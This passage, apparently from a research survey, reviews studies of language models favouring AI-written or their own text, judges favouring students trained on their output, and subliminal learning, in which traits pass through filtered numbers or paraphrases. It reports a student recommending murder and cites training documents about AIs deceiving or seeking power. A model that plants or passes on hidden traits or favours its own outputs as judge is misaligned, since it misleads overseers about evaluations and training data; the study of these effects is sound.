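The shared preference is much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. If a developer used any of these models to choose between human and AI descriptions, it would usually pick the AI one, and switching to another of the five would rarely change that.

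### How small a premium the data could reveal

This design had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a combined premium of 0.034 or more. It would almost certainly have detected a premium of 0.05 but could easily have missed one of 0.02, so the result doesn't show that own-model preference is zero.

The film premium is the largest, and only 8 of the 120 arrangements matched it, but it is also the most open to doubt. Żatuchin exaggerated the certainty of the film and combined premiums by analysing every choice as a separate observation, which made both look highly significant. The cells varied about four times as much as random sampling of choices would predict. In one film cell, three runs of the same test gave 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70, while the number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 142.

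Żatuchin argues that the human and AI versions describe the same item from the same facts. But the models wrote the film summaries from memory, unlike the other descriptions. A model could therefore prefer its own summary because the plot matches what it remembers, even if it has no preference for the style.

Position habits can also distort individual table cells. Llama's choice depended on the order for 72 percent of its own product descriptions, compared with 26 percent of other models' descriptions. This made Llama appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points. When Żatuchin removed the order-dependent choices, Llama favoured its own text by 1.9 points, and Mixtral's apparent preference for its own fell from 12.1 points to 0.2. The two distortions largely cancelled in the average, but the records needed for this check existed for only four rows of the tables, so the distortions may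 not cancel everywhere.

Adding models would improve a future study more than collecting extra choices from the same five. Żatuchin estimates that eight models making 200 choices per cell would detect a premium of 0.05 about as reliably as five models making 3,000.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the paper discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business. If models all prefer the same kind of description, a company can write one for all of them instead of a different one for each. The data are public, so other researchers can check the calculation.

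### A larger premium when models answer questions

Żatuchin applied the same method to the only other published table of this kind that the paper identifies and found a premium of 0.148. The table comes from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), in which Tan, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 questions with two passages each, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. In the part of the data that Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage contained the right answer. Models that had written the other passage themselves gave the right answer less than 22 percent of the time.

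The premium looks bigger than it is, because the scale is different. Tan and colleagues score reliance on the AI passage as

$$\frac{g-r}{g+r}$$

where $g$ and $r$ are the shares of answers that match the AI passage and the Wikipedia passage. This runs from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.148 corresponds to about 7.4 percentage points. That is still well above the 1.9 points in the recommendation data.

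A model's own passage also tends to contain the answer the model would give without any passage. For example, one question was about the Allies' name for a German defence line in the First World War. The model-written passage gave "Westwall", while the Wikipedia extract gave the correct name, the Hindenburg Line. A model that would answer "Westwall" unaided may choose its own passage because it contains that answer, regardless of style.

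Tan and colleagues tested for this by keeping only questions where the model's unaided answer differed from both passages. On those questions, the average score was 0.575 for a model's own passages and 0.470 for other models' passages, a difference of about 0.10. Prior belief, measured this way, therefore explains only part of the effect. The check may be incomplete because a model can assign substantial probability to several answers but state only one.

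Most of the remaining preference seems to apply to model families. On the same filtered questions, passages by the other model from the same developer averaged about 0.54, close to the score for a model's own passages, while passages by the other developer's models averaged about 0.43. This is suggestive at best, because there were only two families and each pair of models had a different set of questions.

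The general preference for AI passages also had causes unrelated to authorship. The AI passages repeated more of the question's wording, and the Wikipedia extracts stopped after 100 words, often mid-sentence. When the researchers cut off the AI passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's reliance on them fell from about 88 to 74 percent, and the larger Llama 2 model's fell from about 80 to 61 percent.

### Older and newer models

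The models in these two experiments were all released in 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues on which web pages AI search engines favour. Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 percent of the rules describing those preferences, which suggests that newer models also largely agree on what they favour. In grading, however, recent models still favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight recent models ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did.

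The version of GPT-4 that Laurito and colleagues used dates from November 2023, when AI text was still a small part of the web. The shared preference therefore can't have required large amounts of AI text in web crawls, although model-written examples in post-training may have contributed to it.

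## Fine-tuning on human and on model-written text, then measuring preference

Researchers can test whether training on model-written text makes a model prefer such text by fine-tuning copies of one model on writing by different authors, human and model, and comparing the copies' judgments. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) did this with Llama models in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, and their experiment comes closer than any other to testing every step from training to preference.

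### Llama models trained on three kinds of answers

The researchers took Databricks-Dolly-15K, a set of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers, and had language models answer them too. They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on each of three kinds of text: the human answers, answers from one Llama model, and answers from a mixture of four models. For the 8B model, the model-written answers came from models of about the same size. For the 70B model, they trained separate copies on answers from small, medium and large models. One copy of each model therefore learned from answers that the same model had written before fine-tuning.

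Each copy then judged summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. It compared summaries by the original Llama, three other models of similar size and a person, two at a time and in both orders. A source's score, $S$, is the average probability the judge gave to choosing that source's summary. Schaffelder and Gatt calculate two biases from these scores:

$$\text{own-text bias} = S_{\text{Llama}} - \bar{S}_{\text{other models}}$$

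$$\text{model-text bias} = \bar{S}_{\text{all models}} - S_{\text{human}}$$

Before fine-tuning, the 8B judge scored Llama's summaries 0.80, the other models' 0.57, 0.59 and 0.49, and the human-written ones 0.05. The other three models average 0.55, so the own-text bias is about 0.25 (0.80 − 0.55). All four models average 0.61, so the model-text bias is about 0.56 (0.61 − 0.05).

| Training text | 8B, own-text bias | 8B, model-text bias | 70B, own-text bias | 70B, model-text bias |
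|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| One model's answers | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Several models' answers | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | −0.013 | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Fine-tuning lowered both biases in every case, and human answers usually lowered them most. This goes against the prediction that a model trained on its own text will favour that text more. The 8B model's own-text bias fell from 0.258 to 0.193 after it trained on its own answers, and the 70B model's fell from 0.238 to 0.179.

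However, the fine-tuned copies differ from one another in the predicted order. For both judges, and for every size of model that wrote the answers, own-text bias was highest after training on answers from one model, lower after training on answers from several models, and lowest after training on answers from humans. All the copies judged the same summaries, so the quality of the summaries can't explain the differences. If fine-tuning on short answers makes any judge less decisive, it is fairer to compare the copies with one another than with the original model.

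The 8B judge fine-tuned on human text seems to have lost much of its ability to judge. It gave all five sources scores between 0.49 and 0.51, and a judge that always picked the first summary would do the same. Its writing also got worse. On a test of harmful requests, the rated quality of its answers fell from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5, and one answer was a list of 52 nearly identical tips. Its lack of bias is therefore weak evidence that training on human text removes self-preference.

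The human-trained 70B judge is more informative because it still had clear preferences. Its score for Llama's summaries fell from 0.80 to 0.64, below its score of 0.68 for Qwen's. But those Llama summaries came from the model before fine-tuning, and the human-trained copy may no longer write that way. In the 8B case, the human-trained copy's answers had an average perplexity of 2.68 under the original model, compared with 1.30 for the original model's own answers. A judge that favours text resembling its current style could therefore still show a drop in this test.

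### A wider gap in the ratings

The judges also rated each summary separately from 1 to 5. In these ratings, training on model-written text mostly increased the preference for model-written summaries. The original 70B model rated model-written summaries 1.06 points higher than human ones. Training on human answers reduced this gap to 0.83, while training on model-written answers widened it in all six copies, to between 1.09 and 1.44. In the copy with the widest gap, the average rating for model-written summaries rose from 4.38 to 4.75, while the rating for human summaries hardly changed. The original 8B model had a gap of 0.57, which became 0.65 with training on one model's answers, 0.53 with several models' answers and 0.44 with human answers.

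The two-way comparisons could hardly have shown such an increase in the 70B model, because the original model's model-text bias was already 0.620 and the maximum is 0.625. The five sources' scores always add up to 2.5, so the four models average 0.625 if the human summaries lose every time.

The ratings therefore provide some evidence that model-written training text strengthens a shared preference, but almost no evidence for self-preference. The 70B copies never rated Llama's summaries more than 0.04 points above the other models' average, and they always rated Qwen's higher.

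Neither result is secure, because Schaffelder and Gatt used one model family and 100 articles, fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and gave no error bars for the bias scores. Meta had also already post-trained the models, which may have taught Llama most of what it would learn about its own style.

### Search models trained on rewritten passages

A clearer shift appears in search software. A dense retriever converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how well their numbers match the question's. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) trained four retrievers on questions paired with either human-written passages or Llama 2's paraphrases of them. The retrievers then searched a collection containing both versions.

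After training on human passages from a large set of search questions, the retriever Contriever ranked the human version of the right passage first for 41.7 percent of questions and Llama 2's version first for 14.6 percent. After training on Llama 2's rewrites, the figures were 22.1 and 36.7 percent. All four retrievers, on both datasets, ranked Llama 2's text higher after training on it than after training on the human originals.

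Familiarity doesn't explain the preference well. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own network, the retriever ranked the more predictable passage higher only about half the time.

The training exposed the retrievers to Llama 2's style and also marked Llama 2's passages as the right answers. Contriever also came to favour Llama 2's text after training on MS MARCO, a standard human-written collection, so the preference doesn't require model-written training text. Retrievers also don't write anything, so they have no text of their own to prefer.

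### Judges that favour models trained on their text

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the models being judged rather than the judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, producing three "students" from each base model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged pairs of the students' answers to two benchmarks.

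For two judges, A and B, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

$W_{AA}$ is the win rate of A's student when A judges, and $\bar{W}_A$ is that student's average win rate across both judges. $W_{BB}$ and $\bar{W}_B$ are the same figures for B. If each student wins 60 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other's does, both averages are 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

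| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. The formula measures how far two judges disagree in the expected direction, so one biased judge would be enough to produce a large score. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini may account for most of the effect.

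Li and colleagues then tested three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training text, using the Mistral-based GPT-4o and Gemini students. The score was 23.6 percent when the writer and judge were the same model. It was still 19.3 to 22.3 percent when the writer was itself a student of the judge, so that the style passed through two rounds of training. When the writer and judge only belonged to the same family, it was 8.9 percent for closely related models and 2.8 percent for more distantly related ones.

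The judges did not need to recognise their students' writing to favour it. When asked to identify it, they were right between 30 and 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A separately trained classifier was right 82.4 percent of the time about which of the three students had written an answer, so the answers did contain traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, but reduced it only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for Llama and Gemini.

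When Li and colleagues trained students on the judges' choices between pairs of answers, without using text by the judges, the score was 5.2 percent. This is some evidence that training on a judge's choices can pass its preferences to another model, but in this experiment training on the judge's writing passed on far more of them.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found no such favouritism in a small test with newer models. Two small student models learned to act as a dental hygiene coach from increasing amounts of Claude-generated data. The scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave them did not consistently rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of data grew. Perhaps the smallest set, 1,000 examples, had already taught the students Claude's style.

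Preference leakage is compatible with the drop in self-preference that Schaffelder and Gatt found, because they fine-tuned the judge, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model being judged. A model can pass its style to a student and favour the student's text without its preference for that style becoming any stronger. The loop could therefore continue through the training data if a developer trains a new system on a model's text and then uses that model to judge which system is best, since the judgement would favour the model's style.

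### Models that use another model's name

All these experiments used fine-tuning, which involves far less text than pretraining. Some models give the wrong name when asked who they are, which is one sign that the wider mix of training text affects a model's idea of itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists early cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin.

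Two surveys posted on the forum LessWrong show how common it still is for models to misidentify themselves. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, at least 36 of 102 models claimed to be a different model at least once. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 percent of its answers. A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, asked 190 models short questions in eight languages. About 60 percent of them gave a wrong name at least once, but the typical model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. When Kimi K2.5 gave another name, it was nearly always Claude. OLMo's chat models tended to say they were ChatGPT. Both surveys avoided services that add hidden instructions, which could have supplied a name.

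The surveys suggest several reasons why a model might give another model's name as its own. After ChatGPT's release, most online text about AI assistants was about ChatGPT, so a new model could learn that assistants are called ChatGPT. Developers may also train on the output of another company's model, a practice called distillation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. But some Claude models call themselves DeepSeek or Qwen when asked in Chinese, and text from DeepSeek and Qwen on the Chinese web seems a more likely cause of this than distillation. Other models lack a stable identity. One gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen different names.

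A model that calls itself Claude doesn't necessarily write like Claude. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 93 percent of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, even though K2.5 tends to call itself Claude. Three strong models, Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each attributed at least 89 percent of the later Kimi K3's texts to Claude. They noted the same dry wit in K3's writing as in Claude's, a similarity that distillation from Claude would produce.

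The same experiment shows that the poor results in *Know Thyself?* no longer hold for the strongest models. These three models named the right developer for at least about 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without seeing the original request. A current Claude model could therefore probably recognise Claude's writing on an ordinary web page.

Naming the exact version was much harder. Opus 5.5 named it for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of those by the 24 models released in 2026. The web contains more text labelled with older models' names, so seeing such text in training probably helps with naming the version. It can't be essential for recognising a developer's general style, because Opus 5.5 also identified the developers of two models released after it. Desai and colleagues did not test whether recognising a text made a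 model rate it higher.

A model that misidentifies itself could also favour different text as a result. Lehr and colleagues found that models tend to favour the name of whichever model they identify as. A Kimi model that identifies as Claude might therefore favour text labelled as Claude's, but neither survey tested this.

### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining text can affect how an assistant behaves after post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For two versions, they added model-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one version and deceived people or sought power in the other. The researchers then asked the models to choose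 between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

The base model with no added documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Adding the bad examples raised this to 51 percent, and adding the good ones lowered it to 9 percent. The good examples also reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 percent on scenarios that none of the added documents covered.

All the models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with no additions. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the model with no additions, so an effect in a base model doesn't reliably predict the effect in the finished assistant.

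*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a possible explanation from Marks and colleagues, who propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The same process could give an assistant the name ChatGPT if assistants have that name in its training text.

This makes it plausible that pretraining could also shape an assistant's taste in writing, but Tice and colleagues did not test that. Language models wrote both sets of added documents, so the large difference between the two versions came from what the documents described, not from models having written them.

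### The missing pretraining experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how much text in a model's own style is in its pretraining data and then tested whether the model recognises or prefers that style. Comparing two pretrained copies, as suggested earlier, would be a start, but comparing three would be more informative. Researchers could choose an existing model, A, and give all three copies the same post-training on A's answers, so that they all write roughly like A.

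The copies would differ only in their pretraining text. The first would be trained on web pages rewritten by A, the second on the same pages rewritten by an unrelated model, B, and the third on the human originals. If only the first copy improved at recognition, that would suggest an effect of A's particular style, while equal gains in the first two would suggest an effect of model-written text in general. Further versions could vary the share of rewritten pages to test whether the effect grows steadily with it.

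The recognition test should present one text at a time, without the original request, as it would appear in a web crawl. The texts should be of similar quality and come from A, B and people. Researchers should tell the model that half the texts are its own, as in the test by St. Amand and colleagues. In a separate test, every model should choose between the same pairs of texts, so that researchers can subtract the preferences all the models share. Researchers should run both tests after each stage of training, since post-training on A's answers might hide any difference pretraining made.

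The amount of computing required is probably the main reason nobody has done this. Each of the main runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre processors. The models they trained may also be too small, because the entropy effect that G. and Lindsey measured was largest at about 70 billion parameters. Training a model that large on the same amount of text would take roughly ten times as long, or 200,000 hours.

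An experiment could use less compute by adding the text only at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues tried this with a final billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, their model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, nearly the same as the 13.2 percent when they added examples throughout pretraining. At their rate of computing, a billion tokens would take about 36 hours for a model of their size and 370 for one with 70 billion parameters, plus the time for post-training. Researchers could start from an open base model, but text added so late might not affect recognition in the same way as text spread throughout pretraining.

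## Number sequences and paraphrases that pass on a model's traits

The fine-tuning experiments so far used text with a visible style. Model-written text can also pass on a trait that readers can't detect in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

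### Owls and lists of numbers

The main experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.

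When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers chose owls 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes another control, in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers. The effect fell sharply, even though the data contained the same numbers.

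Live Science's headline comes from a version of the experiment in which the teacher model had learned to behave badly. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but a student model still recommended murder to a user who was fed up with their husband. Teachers also passed on traits through computer code and worked maths solutions.

The preference generally passed from teacher to student only when both started with the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), not when they came from independently trained models.

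### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any input at all, that step can't move it away from the teacher. In symbols,

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0$$

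where $\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in the teacher's weights and $\Delta\theta_S$ is the student's step. The dot product is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are at right angles.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, closes that gap by moving the student's weights by $\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Taking the dot product with the teacher's change gives a square, which can't be negative:

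$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose a network has two weights and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$. The teacher's weights change by (0.3, −0.1), which raises its output by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the student's weights change by 0.1 × (1, 2), or (0.1, 0.2). The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is positive, at 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. If the teacher's weights had changed by (0.2, −0.1), its output would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

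The input affects the result only through $J$, which is why lists of numbers can pass on a trait. If the teacher's change made it more likely to name owls, a student step in a similar direction will tend to do the same. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. Its training must also close the gap that existed between the two models before the teacher changed.

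### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only one small step, while fine-tuning takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that didn't represent anything. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student had never trained on real digits, it then classified them correctly 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

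About 78 percent of the student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. They left the harmful steps unchanged, which probably made the drop larger. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that part of the alignment persists over many steps, but the guarantee is less clean than for a single step.

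The theorem also doesn't determine how much of a trait will pass to the student. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and students copied only its outputs for handwritten digits. A narrow student network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's rate of confusion, while networks with a standard design for images picked up almost none.

The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only its prompt had. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a prompt can be enough. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the numbers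 lost nearly all their effect on the student.

The teacher's shift towards cats makes it more likely to mention them and also changes which numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A different model represents cats differently, so its own shift towards cats doesn't help it predict those numbers. Blank and colleagues found that shifting OLMo-3 7B towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

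### Teachers and students from different models

A trait can pass from teacher to student even if the two models don't share a starting point. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and varied how closely the teacher and student were related. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. In the table, "starting weights" are the random values a model has before pretraining. The middle column gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. The last column gives the typical rise among those students only.

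| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

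The effect therefore also occurs between unrelated models, but it is much weaker. Even models that started from the same random weights passed on much less, once pretrained separately, than two copies of one finished model did. Tang and colleagues add that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after heavy fine-tuning had weakened the student's general language ability.

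They also tested how simple the signal could be by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. Between 40 and 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. This differs from the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano, where order mattered more. In some small models, a slight preference for certain numbers is enough to carry much of the trait.

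### Paraphrases

Real training data contains few lists of numbers but a lot of rephrased text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a paraphrase can pass on a preference while keeping the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano in its prompt that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, several times each. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal.

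They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. A control copy was trained on paraphrases written without the animal prompt. The copy whose teacher had the dolphin prompt chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did, and the eagle copy chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases were much smaller for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points), and the 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

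For dolphins and eagles, the researchers repeated the test with sentences that insulted the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, the preference did not change significantly, so frequent mentions of the animal can't explain the rise.

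The teacher seems to have softened the insults only rarely. A second model flagged 1 to 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers read these and found seven softened or reversed insults about dolphins and two about eagles. No one else checked the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The significance tests also measure variation between questions, not how much the result would change if the researchers generated new paraphrases and trained again, so the small effects for elephants and wolves are especially uncertain.

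### The LoRA objection

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves memory by leaving a model's original weights fixed and training a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is a matrix of original weights, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The rank, $r$, is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

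The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences at many ranks. The effect was usually weak at low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ones. With a teacher that favoured wolves, for example, the student mentioned wolves in 1 percent of its answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. Full fine-tuning produced no such effect. A preference for dolphins did not pass to the student at any rank, although it had the largest effect in the paraphrase study, which used a different model.

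The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. One student was trained on the wolf numbers with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent with a prompt calling it Qwen. For students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The preference seems to have become tied to words that appeared in every training example.

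Full fine-tuning also failed to pass on the trait in the three models that Blank and colleagues tested, but it can work. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by adjusting all its weights. Other researchers returned to Qwen2.5-7B, tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, and used up to a million examples instead of 10,000. The trait then passed at every rank and under full fine-tuning, which needed the most data. The digit classifiers didn't use LoRA either, and LoRA isn't part of the theorem.

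Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile, but "artifact" is too strong a word for it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 nano results depend on LoRA. The need for matching prompts may matter less in practice than in these tests, because developers usually train and release an assistant with the same hidden markers around each message. Nief and colleagues found that those markers alone were sometimes enough to trigger the preference.

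### Absorbing a signal without recognising it

In subliminal learning, a model's text can influence a closely related model without any visible style, so a filter for stock phrases or em dashes would miss the signal. But the student doesn't have to recognise who wrote the text. Each training step makes the teacher's numbers slightly more likely, and the same change in the weights happens to make owls more likely too. In their MIT lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) stress that the models are not deliberately encoding or decoding a message.

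Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated uniformly random numbers without a teacher model, so there was no author to recognise. They calculated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then left selected numbers out of the training. This changed which animal the model named. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds.

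It is also uncertain whether students acquire an actual preference. The owl teacher in the *Nature* paper and most later teachers liked their assigned animal, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't separate a liking for owls from a tendency to mention them. The same distinction would matter for style, since a model could learn to write in a certain way without rating that kind of writing more highly.

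The need for a close relationship between models also limits where the effect could strengthen a model's preference for its own text. Pretraining a new model starts from new random weights, so hidden signals in an older model's text should have only a weak effect. Rephrased web text often comes from another developer's model, which makes a strong effect unlikely there too. A strong effect is much more likely when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own sampled answers, or trains several assistants from one base model.

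None of these experiments tested whether a student became better at recognising its teacher's writing or more inclined to favour it. Researchers could test the second possibility by training a teacher to rate its own prose above equally good text, having it write only numbers, and fine-tuning a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers. If the student then favoured the teacher's prose more than a control copy did, it would have picked up the teacher's preference without seeing any of that prose in training.

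## Training each model on the output of the last

The last step in the argument is that a model's output re-enters training and the effect grows. Most research on repeated training concerns model collapse, which can occur without a model recognising or favouring its own style. These studies show how quickly small errors build up and how much original data is needed to contain them. Similar calculations apply to a preference for a style.

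### The 2024 experiment with OPT-125M

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. This lowered the model's average perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The researchers then had the model continue every 64-token block of the training text for another 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, had that model write another, and repeated the process up to generation nine.

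In one version, the team kept none of the original text after the first model. They reported a loss in performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although they don't explain why it starts below 34. In the other version, they included a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

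The writing deteriorated badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would almost never have produced.

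The test was harsher than ordinary practice, because developers don't throw away all their human text. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes variety from the start. But the test was mild in one respect, because every prompt was a real passage, which kept bringing even the models trained without original text back to the original topics.

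### Why rare content disappears first

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error that can build up over generations:

- Statistical error arises because each dataset is a finite sample. It would vanish with unlimited data.
- Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data. If the data have two separate peaks, a single bell curve will put a lot of probability in the gap between them.
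- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, and can remain even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

Statistical error affects rare content most. If a fact appears in a share $q$ of a model's texts, the probability that a sample of $M$ texts leaves it out completely is

$$(1-q)^M$$

A fact that appears in one text in a hundred has a 0.004 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts. For a fact that appears in one text in a thousand, the chance is 37 percent. If the next model learns only from this sample, it cannot recover a missing fact, and neither can later models trained the same way. A common fact that is underrepresented in one round can still become more frequent again in the next.

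### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

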